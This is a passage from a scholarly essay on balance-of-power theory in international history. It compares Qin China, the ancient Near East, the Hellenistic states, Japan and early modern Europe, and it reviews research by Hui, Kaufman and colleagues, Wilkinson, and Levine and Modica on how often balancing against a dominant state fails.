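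This is good evidence that Europe was harder to unite than China, but it explains less about the three bids for dominance. The simulation ends in 1500, just as they begin. It leaves out alliances, reforms and new weapons, because strategic choices would have made it too slow to run. It also unifies China too late. Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BCE, about seven centuries before the simulated China is even half unified by this measure. The researchers correctly reply that much of the south stayed outside Chinese control for a long time after Qin. But Qin still expanded much faster than geography alone would predict, and Hui's reforms are an obvious possible explanation.

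Hui also objects that Qin had to cross real barriers, including the Taihang mountains and the Yellow River. This is compatible with the model, which makes unification more likely, not certain. The researchers suggest that balancing was probably never workable in China because resisting a state that controlled the northern plain was futile. That is harder to accept, given that states checked one another for three centuries before Qin's rise and a coalition defeated Qin in 247 BCE.

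### When Europeans allied against the leader

Levy and Thompson look at the alliances states actually made. They ask, for Europe and the world's oceans separately, whether a greater concentration of power led the other great powers to form more and larger coalitions against the leader.

Coalitions against the leading power were frequent in Europe, but at sea they were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated. Levy and Thompson conclude that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is not puzzling, because a leading sea power does not normally provoke one.

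The distinction helps explain how Britain could become the world's strongest naval power while its neighbours were worrying about France, and then use the resulting wealth to pay for coalitions on land. There were exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch all fought Britain and it lost most of its North American colonies.

Critics question how much such coalitions support balance-of-power theory. Paul Schroeder, Randall Schweller and others argue that resistance to Napoleon was weak for most of his career. Some critics also deny that a state is balancing when it only fights back after being attacked, which would rule out Russia in 1812. Counting coalitions doesn't measure whether they worked. Great powers allied against the leading state in both 1805 and 1813, but the first coalition collapsed within months, while the second took Paris.

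### Balancing or difficult conquest?

The political scientist John Vasquez argues that overexpansion, not balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutrals and allies, as Qin did, so what matters is how well the conqueror plans those attacks. She thinks that balancing and the costs of expansion, even together, cannot explain the European outcome without the weakness of the conquerors.

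The answer seems to differ from one bid to the next. The Habsburgs would probably have failed even against a much less determined opposition. Charles V captured the king of France but still did not obtain Burgundy, and he could not pay the army that had won his victories. His enemies made things worse by attacking on several fronts, but it is hard to imagine him governing France even without those attacks.

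Coalitions mattered more against Louis XIV. He gave up conquests in 1668 and 1697 when several states opposed him together, and he gained most when they were divided. But he was fighting for provinces, so the coalitions did more to protect parts of the Netherlands and Germany, and perhaps Spain's independence from France, than to save Europe from a universal empire.

Napoleon's defeat is the hardest case to explain without balancing. Conquest was clearly not too difficult for him in central Europe, where he had beaten every army by 1809. The disaster in Russia was overexpansion, as Vasquez says, but within months he had a new army and was winning battles against two great powers. He lost after Austria joined them and his German allies deserted. If Austria had stayed neutral in August 1813, as Prussia had in 1805, he might well have kept much of his empire.

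The coalition that beat Napoleon came together only after he had lost an army of several hundred thousand men, mostly through his own mistakes. Five earlier coalitions that included Britain had failed to stop him or the French governments before him, the last of them in 1809.

### Conquest overseas

European states that couldn't absorb one another had much more success at conquest outside Europe. In 1521, the year Charles V first went to war with Francis I, a few hundred Spaniards and many thousands of local allies captured the Aztec capital. Spaniards overthrew the Inca empire in the 1530s. Charles gained more land in America than he ever won in Europe, at very little cost to his treasury.

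Hui notes that Europeans used tactics against colonial populations that they rarely used on one another, and suggests that colonies served as an outlet for these tactics. Norms among European rulers may have contributed to the difference, but so did opportunity. In America, smallpox killed a large share of the people who might have resisted, and those under attack had no time to copy European weapons, as a European neighbour would have done.

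India is a closer comparison, because its states had large armies, gunpowder and experienced diplomats. The conqueror was the English East India Company, a private business with its own soldiers. This complicates the simple version of Hui's argument, since the company was the kind of intermediary that she thinks weakens a state. But after it gained control of Bengal's revenue in 1765, the company collected taxes directly and used them to pay Indian soldiers, so each conquest helped finance the next. Its rivals also failed to unite. The Marathas and the state of Hyderabad helped it defeat Mysore in 1792, and in 1803 it went to war with the Marathas.

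## How often balancing has failed across world history

One power subdued the rest in four of the five systems described so far; the exception is early modern Europe. We can't estimate how often balancing fails from these cases, because systems that ended in a famous empire attract more historians than those that stayed divided. An estimate requires a list of systems chosen without regard to how they ended, and a consistent way of recording what happened in each. Two projects have come closest. Kaufman and colleagues compared systems outside modern Europe, and the political scientist David Wilkinson recorded the power structures of whole civilizations at regular intervals.

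### Eight studies outside modern Europe

The comparative project began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 2003. Kaufman and colleagues objected that scholars had developed balance-of-power theory from European history and then tested it on the same history. European evidence can refute the theory or confirm it for Europe, but cannot confirm it elsewhere. The group therefore turned to systems that most political scientists hardly knew. In 2007 it published the book and a joint article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues 2007).

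| Subject of the study | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and its neighbours | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the system and then collapsed |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia was the strongest power but did not conquer mainland Greece |
| Hellenistic states and Rome | About 200 BCE | Rome became the only great power |
| The Roman constitution | Republic and empire | Rome built an empire and lost its republic |
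| India | About 600–232 BCE | The Maurya empire took over most of the subcontinent |
| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin conquered its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China led the system, while Korea, Japan and Vietnam governed themselves |

The study tested balance-of-power theory's claims about both outcomes and behaviour, including whether states resist again once a dominant power weakens. It covered behaviour partly out of fairness to the theory, since a test of outcomes alone would have refuted it at once. In the cases studied, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

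The project counted only action against the strongest power in the system as balancing. Many scholars have treated classical Greece as the model of a balancing system, usually with the rivalry of Athens and Sparta in mind. The project therefore looked instead at how the Greeks responded to Persia, which was far stronger than either. The Polish political scientist Andrzej Gałganek (2011), in *Historyzacja pojęcia „równowaga siły” w nauce o stosunkach międzynarodowych*, summarizes the evidence. The Greek world had about 1,500 separate communities, but only about 40 joined the league that fought the Persian invasion of 480 BCE. Argos stayed neutral and Thebes supported the Persians. Modern estimates give the league about 40,000 heavy infantry and 350 warships, against perhaps 200,000 soldiers and 1,000 warships on the Persian side.

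The Greek league defeated Persia, and mainland Greece stayed independent even though most Greek cities had not balanced against Persia. The league's fleet fought well, but Persia also had trouble supplying its army across the straits and faced revolts elsewhere. Sparta later defeated Athens with a fleet that Persia had paid for, and for decades afterward the leading Greek cities competed for Persian support.

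### Magadha, the Aztecs and the Incas

According to Buddhist texts, northern India had sixteen major states in about 600 BCE. Some were kingdoms and others were republics governed by councils of leading families. Magadha, a kingdom on the lower Ganges, annexed its eastern neighbour Anga and then fought the kingdom of Kosala and the Vajji confederacy, a league of republics to the north. In Jain tradition, chiefs from Kosala and several republics joined the Vajjis against Magadha. In the Buddhist version, a minister of Magadha concluded that nobody could beat the Vajjis while they were united, so he went to live among them and spread suspicion until they would no longer fight together. By the middle of the fourth century, Magadha held most of the Ganges plain. Chandragupta Maurya seized its throne in about 321 and conquered the Indus region. In a settlement with the first Seleucid king, he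 gave 500 elephants and received land further west. His grandson Ashoka conquered Kalinga, on the east coast, and ruled most of the subcontinent until he died in 232. The empire broke up about fifty years later.

The Aztec empire grew out of a successful balancing coalition. In 1428 Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan defeated Azcapotzalco, the strongest city in the Valley of Mexico, then used their alliance to conquer other cities. They usually left local rulers in place and demanded tribute, which is closer to hegemony than to empire. They never subdued Tlaxcala, which supplied many of the local allies who helped Spain take Tenochtitlan in 1521. The Incas of Cusco, in Peru, began to expand at about the same time and went much further. In less than a century they conquered most of the Andes, including the coastal kingdom of Chimor, their largest rival. They appointed provincial governors,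 built roads and storehouses, and resettled whole communities, much as Assyria had. They had just fought a civil war over the throne when the Spaniards arrived in 1532.

The evidence for all three empires is poor. The Indian texts were written long after the events, and nearly all the written accounts of the Aztecs and Incas date from after the Spanish conquest. The story of the minister and the Vajjis is as hard to verify as the stories about Qin's bribes. But the American cases are especially valuable because these states had no contact with Eurasia and could not have learned empire-building from Rome or Persia.

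Deudney argues that small republics could make up for their weakness by forming a stable confederation. The Vajjis had done this, and it apparently made them formidable. But if the Buddhist story is even roughly true, a confederation can collapse for the same reasons as an alliance, since its members still have to trust one another.

### What the project concluded

In Gałganek's summary, the joint article found that stable domination by one state, which usually grew into a universal empire, was as much a historical norm as multipolarity. States made alliances and strengthened themselves against rising powers, but these efforts did not prevent hegemony in the way the theory predicts. Balancing was seldom the main reason that no state came to dominate or that a dominant state did not last. More often, the leading state could not administer what it had conquered, or the system expanded and brought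 in new powers.

The last chapter of the 2007 book extends the test to a larger group of systems, covering most of known international history, and counts the decades they spent in each polarity. Overall, the book concludes that international systems have no general tendency toward balance.

If domination and multipolarity are both normal, we can infer little about which to expect just from knowing that a group of states forms a system, so the finding does not show that systems tend toward empire.

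### The critics

In *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni made three main criticisms of the joint article by Wohlforth and his colleagues. She argued that they had misunderstood balance-of-power theory, that their hypotheses were too general to test productively, and that their historical evidence was too limited to judge what had caused the outcomes. They replied in *The Comedy of Errors?* The 2007 book already contains a partial answer to each criticism.

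On the first criticism, Kaufman and colleagues took their version of the theory from Waltz and Levy rather than inventing a weak one to refute. Their definition of balancing is easier to criticize. The Greek states that asked for Rome's help in 201 BCE thought they were resisting the most dangerous kings they faced. This counts as balancing under Walt's definition, in which states balance against the greatest threat, but not under the project's, because Rome was stronger than either king. The narrower definition led the project to find less balancing but did not affect its findings about outcomes.

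The second criticism is partly right. The book tests the claim that balance is the "normal, ubiquitous state" of every system, and a few long-lived empires are enough to refute that. A supporter of the theory could make the weaker claim that resistance by states makes balance more common. Simply counting balanced decades can't test this, because nobody knows how often systems would be balanced without resistance. But the book also tests more exact predictions, such as those about nearby and distant states, which historians can check case by case.

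The most serious criticism concerns the evidence. We can be confident that Qin conquered six states and that Ashoka ruled most of India. But we often cannot establish whether earlier rulers saw the danger or meant their alliances to prevent it, as the disputes over the coalition at Qarqar illustrate. This weakens the project's findings about why balances failed much more than its finding that they often failed.

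Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, the review article that his blog post announced, mostly supports the project's verdict on the stronger versions of the theory. He also thinks that the debate has confused three kinds of theory:

- *Balance-of-power theory* holds that pressures within the system repeatedly produce a balance.
- *Theories of power balances* explain when several states have roughly equal power, whatever the reason.
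- *Theories of balancing* explain when and how states try to check a stronger one.

The project's results are mainly evidence against the first kind of theory. A scholar can accept all of these results and still have a good theory of when states make alliances. The distinction also affects a dispute over whether milder actions, such as diplomatic obstruction, count as balancing. Nexon thinks many objections to a broader definition are no longer convincing once one separates the three kinds of theory, but he does not think a broader definition can reconcile balance-of-power theory with the evidence.

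On Duck of Minerva, Nexon wrote that he is also uneasy about the weak version of the theory, which drops Waltz's prediction about outcomes. Theories of hegemony also hold that relative power matters a great deal when no government stands above states, so a balance-of-power theory that claims no more than this is hard to tell apart from its rivals. He wants scholars to study balancing in its own right, whether or not they are realists.

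Later research has moved in the same direction. Levy and Thompson studied when European states ally against the leading state. Møller treated Europe's balance as the outcome to be explained, as the title of his 2014 article, *Why Europe Avoided Hegemony*, shows.

### Wilkinson's seven power structures

The eight studies have different authors, periods and questions, which makes their results hard to combine. Wilkinson applied a single set of rules to long, unbroken stretches of time. He defines a civilization, or world system, as a network of states that have cities and that make alliances and war with one another. In his early work he asked only whether such a network consisted of independent states or formed a universal empire. He came to think these two categories left out too much and replaced them with seven.

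| Structure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nonpolarity | Many small states and no great power |
| Multipolarity | More than three great powers |
| Tripolarity | Three great powers |
| Bipolarity | Two great powers |
| Unipolarity without hegemony | One superpower that the other states do not generally follow |
| Hegemony | One superpower leading subject states that still govern themselves |
| Empire | One centralized state ruling the vast majority of the system's people and territory |

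Wilkinson's multipolarity is narrower than the usual term, which also covers systems with three great powers.

For the Near East he coded every tenth year from 1500 to 700 BCE, for 81 snapshots. He first wrote a narrative of each decade from the work of specialist historians, then used it to classify the system in the decade's final year. When a king claimed supremacy over everyone, he coded the system as hegemony if former great powers sent that king tribute and followed his lead. He coded it as unipolarity if they ignored or resisted the king but nobody else had a comparable sphere of influence, and as bipolarity if two kings had spheres of similar size. He gave special weight to events in Syria and Palestine, where the great powers usually met and fought.

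Multipolar and unipolar structures were the most common in these eight centuries, and no snapshot qualified as an empire. Egypt, Assyria and the Hittite kingdom of Asia Minor each at times seemed close to taking over the system, and Egypt came closest. The system also became more stable, with fewer kinds of structure in the later centuries.

Wilkinson compared this record with several theories. The classical European theory of the balance of power matched the sequence of structures but did not explain the behaviour behind it. The best match was a late theory by the historian Arnold Toynbee, in which civilizations alternate between unity and division and neither is the normal state. Toynbee's theory does not explain what causes the alternation.

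Wilkinson's series stops at 700 BCE, a date he calls arbitrary. It therefore leaves out Assyria's capture of Memphis about thirty years later and Persia's conquest of the whole region less than two centuries after the cutoff. By his rule, Persia after 525 BCE would probably count as an empire, since the Greek cities and other outsiders had only a small share of the system's people. He later extended the series to include both conquests in *The Power Configurations of the Central Civilization/World System 1500-300 BC* (2006).

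The codings also depend on difficult judgments. Specialists disagree about the chronology of these centuries, and the fullest records are often conquerors' boasts. When there is a short gap in a state's records, Wilkinson usually assumes that its rulers were busy at home. But he treats a 300-year gap in Elam's records as a collapse and stops counting Elam as a great power. If archaeologists found an Elamite archive from those centuries, some of the codes might change.

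Wilkinson used the same categories for India from 550 BCE to 1800 CE and for East Asia from 1025 BCE to 1850 CE. In *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System* (1999), he reports that the evidence from both regions fails to support the view that multipolarity, hegemony or universal empire is the normal structure. This agrees with Kaufman and colleagues' findings, but they built partly on Wilkinson's earlier studies, so the two results are not fully independent.

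Some kinds of balance may be more fragile than others. The political scientist William Fox suggested in 1944 that systems with three great powers are unstable. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a more recent study of tripolarity and war, examines three cases: the Hellenistic kingdoms of the third century BCE, the Three Kingdoms of China in the third century CE, and China again in the sixth century. It finds that when one of three powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it, as Philip and Antiochus did when Egypt weakened. In both Chinese cases, one state eventually reunited the country. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to treat all balanced systems as equally safe.

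### Balanced for 80 percent of the time

In a hypothetical system, several great powers compete for 400 years before one conquers the others and rules for the last 100 years on record. The system was balanced 80 percent of the time. Someone could cite that figure to show that balance is normal, even though the system ended with one state absorbing all the others.

This partly reconciles Waltz and Gilpin, who were to some extent answering different questions. A system can be balanced in most decades, as Waltz would expect, and still end under a single ruler, as Gilpin would. The 80 percent figure is reassuring about whether an empire will form next year, but not about whether a state will last for centuries.

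The share of time a system is balanced also depends on how long the empire survives after balancing fails. If the conqueror in the example ruled for 160 decades, the system would be balanced only 20 percent of the time, although balancing would still have failed only once. Qin's dynasty fell after fifteen years, while the Han dynasty that followed lasted about four centuries. A count of decades therefore gives the Han much more weight, even though Qin destroyed the old state system.

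A system that is balanced in one decade will usually be balanced in the next, because the same states are still there, so 50 decades are not 50 separate tests of the theory. In the example the structure changes once, so there is only one event to explain. Wilkinson coded East Asia at intervals of 100 years, then 50, then 25. The shorter intervals catch brief changes that the longer ones miss, but they cover the same history, so four times as many snapshots do not make a conclusion four times as secure.

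### Where a system begins and ends

The number of great powers in a system depends on which states are included. The Greek cities alone had two leading powers for much of the fifth century BCE, Athens and Sparta. When Wohlforth and colleagues added Persia, they got a unipolar system in the same years, which turns a famous example of balance into evidence against it. I think Persia is hard to leave out, because it fought in Greece and later paid for Spartan ships, so it clearly affected Greek calculations.

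The boundaries of a state system also change. An empire that rules nearly all of its system can later become one of several great powers without losing any land, because its growth has brought it into contact with new rivals. Researchers will see a return to balance only if they redraw the system's boundary to include those rivals.

The number of cases also depends on where the boundaries between systems are drawn. The project's eight studies cover seven systems, since two of them deal with Rome. Wilkinson places Assyria, Greece and Rome in one "Central" system, which began when the Egyptian and Mesopotamian networks merged in about 1500 BCE and eventually grew to include the whole world. The two East Asian cases also belong to a single system, while Mexico and Peru count separately. That leaves five systems, and early modern Europe would not add a sixth, because it is a later phase of the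 Central one.

These episodes are not independent, because an empire can make the next one in the same region more likely. Persia inherited provinces and roads from Assyria, and the Han inherited Qin's bureaucracy.

### Hegemony and empire

A count that divides systems into only balanced and unbalanced ones puts the system dominated by Ming China in the same group as the one Qin came to rule, although only Qin absorbed the other states. From about 1400, Korea sent tribute to the Ming and accepted a lower rank, but its kings kept their throne, army and laws. The king of Han lost all of these when Qin conquered his state.

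Kaufman and colleagues ask both whether a state leads its system and how much of the system it controls. But their main test compares balance with hegemony and other forms of hierarchy, because balance-of-power theory predicts that neither hegemony nor empire will last. This is a reasonable test of the theory, but it gives a poor estimate of how often states disappear.

In Wilkinson's Near Eastern results, unipolarity was one of the two most common structures, so the system was often unbalanced. But no snapshot qualified as an empire, so no state absorbed the rest. How often balancing seems to have failed therefore depends on which of these findings is cited.

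Some cases don't fit neatly into any of Wilkinson's seven categories. Tokugawa Japan fits best in Watson's band of dominion, but Wilkinson has no category between hegemony and empire, so Japan would probably have to count as a hegemony.

### Why there is no reliable base rate

A base rate of balancing failure would be the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. One possible measure of opportunity is the time that a system spent with several independent powers. In the invented example, one failure in 40 decades gives a rate of 2.5 percent per decade. The same calculation for the five systems in the preceding sections looks like this:

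| System | Years counted | Decades | Did one power come to dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 656–221 BCE | 44 | Yes |
| Near East | 900–525 BCE | 38 | Yes |
| Hellenistic states | 323–188 BCE | 14 | Yes |
| Japan | 1467–1591 CE | 12 | Yes |
| Europe | 1495–1815 CE | 32 | No |

Balancing failed four times in 140 decades, a rate of about 2.9 percent per decade. If the risk were constant, a system would have about a 25 percent chance of falling under one power in any century.

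This figure does not depend much on the dates. It rises to 3.4 percent if the count for China begins in 453 BCE. Counting Assyria's domination as a separate failure, and leaving out the years it lasted, gives 3.7 percent.

The choice of systems matters much more. Four of these five are in the table because one power won. If historians have overlooked other systems that stayed divided for a total of 1,400 years, the true rate would be half as high, and the risk per century would be about 13 percent. Such systems are easy to overlook because small states that never united may have left no imperial archive or founding story.

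The 2007 project has a milder form of this problem. Its study of China ends with the Qin conquest in 221 BCE, and its study of India ends with Ashoka's death in 232 BCE, when the Maurya empire was still near its height. Extending each study by a few decades would have included the empire's collapse. The choice of end dates matters a great deal for estimating how often balancing fails, but hardly at all for testing a universal law, because a single clear counterexample refutes such a law however the researcher found it. The project's main claim is safer because it is about the law.

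An average per decade also hides how much the danger changed over time. Qin's neighbours had little to fear from it in 600 BCE and a great deal to fear in 260 BCE. It may be more useful to count what share of bids for domination succeeded. Of nine bids in China and Europe, one did. In China, Chu, Jin, Wu, Wei and Qi all failed before Qin succeeded, and in Europe the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon failed.

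Defenders have to defeat every bid for domination, so even a small chance of success per bid adds up. If each bid had a one-in-nine chance, six bids would make conquest slightly more likely than not. The estimate is very rough because historians disagree about which rulers were trying to dominate. Louis XIV probably wasn't trying to rule Europe directly, and a ruler who gave up early may not appear on any list of bids.

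## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the five systems, only Europe's survived, so almost anything unique to Europe can look like the reason. Europe had assemblies that could refuse taxes, a powerful church, mountains between its main farming regions, and silver from America. All of these fit the outcome, but so would many irrelevant facts. A cause is more believable if it also explains why the same system stayed balanced in one century and fell to a single state in another.

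| | China | Near East | Greek east | Japan | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage | Qin's officials taxed and conscripted every household | Assyria had provinces and full-time soldiers; Persia took over large kingdoms whole | Rome had huge reserves of Italian soldiers | Nobunaga held the centre; Hideyoshi had the largest army | The Habsburgs inherited vast lands; France had people and, later, conscription |
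| Did rivals copy it? | They had similar reforms but lost the land and people to complete them | No clear sign of it | No | Many already had land surveys and guns | Yes; Prussia rebuilt its army after 1806 |
| How alliances broke | Separate deals, wars among the allies, a dismissed general | Members died, fell from power or came too late | Macedon and the Seleucids never fought Rome together | Two leading members died; others took good terms | Neutrality and separate peaces, until 1813 |
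| How far conquest added to power | Greatly | Greatly for Persia; for Assyria, more once it had provinces | Greatly in Italy; in the east, mainly by removing rivals | Greatly | Little for the Habsburgs; a lot for Napoleon, until his allies deserted |
| Could outside powers enter? | None strong enough did | The Medes helped destroy Assyria; nobody stopped Persia | Rome was the outside power | No | Yes, including the Ottomans, Britain and Russia |
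| How long the victor ruled | 15 years | Assyria held Egypt and Babylonia together for under 20 years; Persia ruled for about two centuries | More than six centuries in Egypt | About 265 years under the Tokugawa | Nobody won; Napoleon dominated the continent for less than ten years |

### Which causes hold up

States cooperated badly in all five systems. European rulers stayed neutral, took bribes and helped the leader rob their neighbours, much as Chinese and Japanese rulers did, so poor cooperation alone can't explain why Europe ended differently. But poor cooperation may still have been necessary for conquest. No state that absorbed its rivals ever had to fight all the other great powers at once, whereas Napoleon did in the autumn of 1813 and lost.

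Better organization is a strong explanation for Qin's success and a good one for Rome's, since no Greek king could match Rome's supply of soldiers. It explains Japan less well, because several lords had surveyed their land and bought guns before Hideyoshi came to power, and he carried out most of his national reforms after his main victories. A state can apparently absorb its rivals with methods they already know, if it gets far enough ahead in size.

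In three of the four absorptions, important states feared another power more than the eventual victor. The eastern Chinese states feared Qi, the Greeks feared Philip and Antiochus, and Babylon feared the Medes. Japan is again the exception, since Nobunaga's neighbours were fighting him within two years of his march on Kyoto. Europeans made a similar mistake when they helped France replace the Habsburgs as the strongest power on the continent, but they had time to recover.

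Location explains little by itself. Qin, Rome and Persia began on the edges of the systems they conquered, but Assyria and Nobunaga began near the middle. Most of Japan is mountainous, and it still came under one ruler. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases either. Greek cities stayed separate in the mountains, but so did Sumerian cities on the plains of Mesopotamia, and the Medes seem to have united in the mountains of Iran. Five cases are too few to test the more specific claim by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues that mountains matter when they separate the best farmland.

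The availability of outside help fits the outcomes better. No outside power saved the weaker states in any of the four absorptions. Nobody outside Japan tried, nobody outside China was strong enough, and Rome took over after the Greeks invited it in. Europe's threatened states could draw on British and Dutch trade and on Russian soldiers. But isolation alone does not produce an empire. The Chinese states checked one another for three centuries without outside help before Qin's reforms, and the three Hellenistic kingdoms did so for most of the third century BCE.

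The conquerors also differed in how well they kept their gains after a setback. A coalition drove Qin back in 247 BCE, but Qin kept most of its conquests. Rome lost much of southern Italy after Cannae and still had enough loyal allies to raise new armies. Nobunaga's organization survived his murder. Napoleon got hundreds of thousands of soldiers from states he had beaten or rewarded, but many of those states turned on him within a year of his retreat from Russia.

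Some of this is hindsight, since historians count as victors only the conquerors who survived every crisis. But the conquerors kept their gains for different reasons, which can be checked separately. For example, Qin governed through county officials, Rome made treaties with the Italians, and Hideyoshi took hostages and granted land.

It is unclear from these cases whether outside help or the fragility of Napoleon's gains did more to save Europe, because the two worked together. Prussia and Bavaria could desert Napoleon partly because a Russian army was in Germany and Britain had money to offer. A lord who deserted Hideyoshi in 1590 would have had no outside power to turn to.

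Hui warns against asking only why checks and balances failed in China, because that question treats Europe as normal. It also helps to ask why they succeeded in Europe. If Napoleon had been able to govern Prussia as Qin governed its counties, the Prussian army would not have existed in 1813, and Russia and Austria would have had to defeat him without it.

### When one conquest is enough

A hypothetical example shows why it matters so much whether a conqueror can use the resources it seizes. The leading state has 30 units of strength, and its three rivals have 25, 25 and 20. Any two rivals could beat the leader together, but they quarrel, none helps the weakest, and the leader conquers it.

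| Share of the victim's strength that the leader gains | Leader against the two survivors | If the leader then conquers another in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 50 against 50 | 75 against 25 |
| 30 percent | 36 against 50 | 43.5 against 25 |

If the leader gains all of the victim's strength, the two surviving rivals can at best match it, and only if both fight, because it is now twice the size of either one. The first failure to rescue a victim may therefore decide the whole contest, even though two of the three rivals are untouched.

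If the leader gains only 30 percent of the victim's strength, the survivors' hesitation cuts their combined advantage from 40 units to 14. But now they have seen what the leader does, and they can still stop it. They can also catch up more easily through reform, because a survivor would have to grow by 44 percent to match the leader on its own, compared with 100 percent in the other case. If they fail again, they get no further chance, because the last state has 25 units against the leader's 43.5.

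The result also depends on how well allies fight together. If the two survivors can use only 80 percent of their combined strength, they have 40 units, and the leader overtakes them once it can use more than half of what it conquered. The leader's losses in the war help the survivors. If it loses 8 units in the conquest, it ends with 42 when it gains all of the conquered strength, but with 28 when it gains only 30 percent, which leaves it weaker than before the war.

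Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2023), in *Evolution from Political Fragmentation to a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy*, reach a similar result by a different route. In their model, more land feeds more people, and a larger population can hold more land. When two states have equal military power, their populations determine how they divide the land:

land of A ÷ land of B = (population of A ÷ population of B)^φ

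The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly a state's population affects how much land it holds. Suppose state A has four times as many people as state B. If φ is 1, A also holds four times as much land, so land per person is the same in both states. Growing larger brings no penalty, and a small but permanent advantage in farming is enough for A to take over eventually. If that advantage raised the ratio of A's population to B's by 5 percent per generation, the ratio would double about every 14 generations. If φ is 0.5, A holds only twice as much land, so its people have half as much each as people in B. A's population therefore grows more slowly, and both states survive.

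Chu and his co-authors apply this to Qin, whose canals they credit with improving its farming. But the dates fit poorly, because they put the two main canals in 256 and 246 BCE, when Qin already held about half of the system. In their model, the state whose rulers tax least for their own enjoyment also has an advantage. Qin's taxes were very heavy, although much of the money went to the army, which the model treats separately. The more serious limit is that they do not measure φ for any real system. They suggest that high mountains kept it below 1 in Europe, but the model has no alliances, so it can't show whether a coalition could have produced the same result.

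### Levine and Modica's theory of hegemony

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica think that conflict normally leads to hegemony, by which they mean one society ruling a whole region, and that powers from outside the region are the main thing that prevents it. They set out their basic model in a chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021), which Bisin and Federico edited. It makes these assumptions:

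- Several societies hold a fixed number of units of land between them, and at most one unit changes hands in each period.
- Each society has a level of *state power*, which includes its ability to tax, conscript and keep order. Societies with more land and more state power are less likely to lose land.
- Luck matters, but only a little, so the weak seldom beat the strong.
- Outside powers can weaken a hegemon. It cannot conquer them in return, because seas, deserts or mountains protect them.

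Levine and Modica measure how unlikely a change is by its *resistance*, r. The probability of a change is roughly ε^r, where ε (epsilon) is a small number that stands for luck. If ε is 0.1, a change with a resistance of 1 happens about once in ten periods, and one with a resistance of 3 about once in a thousand. Over a long time, the system will spend nearly all its periods in the arrangement that is hardest to leave.

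In this model, a balance breaks down easily because the weakest society has no resistance to losing land, and each loss makes the next more likely. Once a hegemon emerges, it is hard to overthrow, because rebels who start with one unit of land have to win several times before it recovers. When outside powers are weak, the system therefore settles into hegemony under a stable society with the most state power. When they are strong enough, hegemonies collapse easily and the system keeps moving between arrangements.

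Societies that only defend themselves do not last, because they lose land now and then and never take any back. The states that stood aside while Qin advanced had the same problem.

The model assumes that a society is harder to dislodge when its enemies' land is divided among several states than when the strongest of them holds it all. This is reasonable, since allies fight less well than a single army, but it favors the theory by assuming part of the coalition weakness that balance-of-power theorists want to test. The model's societies also never decide whether to form a coalition.

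The model also predicts that a hegemon will survive many revolts, some of them long, and then fall quickly when one comes at a bad moment. A confused period of many competing societies should follow, until one gets far enough ahead to take the rest without serious setbacks. Levine and Modica compare this with the end of China's last dynasty, the Qing, which put down repeated revolts between 1839 and 1910 and then fell in less than a year. Warlords, Nationalists, Communists and Japanese invaders fought over the country for the next 35 years, and the Communists then took most of it in about three.

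That is only one case, chosen because its details were well documented, but the last stage of the prediction fits the absorptions here fairly well. Qin needed 9 years to conquer its six rivals, Rome 12 years to defeat Philip and Antiochus, Persia 25 years to take four kingdoms, and Hideyoshi 9 years to finish unifying Japan after Nobunaga's death. These systems had lasted for generations or centuries before they were conquered. A threatened state that waits until conquest is obviously under way may have very little time left.

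Levine and Modica explain why some regions stay divided by assuming that outsiders help whichever side is losing, so that winning no longer makes the next victory easier. They use the Korean War as an example. In 1950 the United States and its allies were close to defeating North Korea, and their success brought China in on the other side.

The timing of outside help matters. If outsiders support a state only when it has lost nearly everything, they save it, but it is too weak to recover, and the two sides go on fighting over a small strip of land. Levine and Modica call this a *hot peace*. If help comes earlier, the state may be strong enough to push its enemy back until outsiders rescue the enemy too. The front then moves back and forth for years, as Levine and Modica think it did in Vietnam. So outside help can preserve a balance while causing terrible suffering for the people living in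 it.

A later version, which Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, apply to two thousand years of history, adds fortifications and politics inside each state. Each society has military elites and commercial elites. In an *extractive* society, the soldiers take a lot from the merchants. In an *inclusive* one they take less. The model has three long-run outcomes:

| Outside powers | Fortifications | Usual outcome |
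|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong or weak | One extractive society rules everyone |
| Strong | Strong | Extractive societies balance one another |
| Strong | Weak | Inclusive societies balance one another, if they are inclusive enough |

Behind good walls, a few defenders are enough, and extra effort makes little difference. Once cannons can break the walls, a state's survival depends on how hard its people will fight, and merchants in an inclusive society fight hard because they have a lot to lose. They also have little interest in ruling anyone else, since the soldiers would collect the profits. If an inclusive society does conquer its neighbour, its merchants won't try very hard to stop a revolt, and the balance soon returns.

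On this account, cannons weakened walls in both China and Europe, but the Mongol conquests led most Mongols to settle far from Mongolia. This left China without strong outsiders, and it came under one extractive state, while Europe still had England as a strong outsider.

Levine and Modica tested the theory on 15 periods in China, India and Europe, and it gave the right outcome in 14. The exception is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, where they expected a balance and found an empire. The result is less impressive because ten of the 15 periods were balances of some kind, so always guessing "balance" would be right ten times about whether there was a balance. When Levine and Modica read their uncertain data on outsiders in the least favourable way, the score fell to 12. They judge the strength of outsiders mainly by population, and they found no demographic studies of Mongolia before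 modern times.

The test also provides little evidence about the five systems compared here. It leaves out Japan, Assyria and Persia. Its Chinese data begin in 202 BCE, after Qin had conquered the other states and fallen, and its Roman data begin in 149 BCE, nearly forty years after Rome became the only great power in the Greek east. Levine and Modica say the model stops applying in the sixteenth century, so it doesn't cover Louis XIV or Napoleon.

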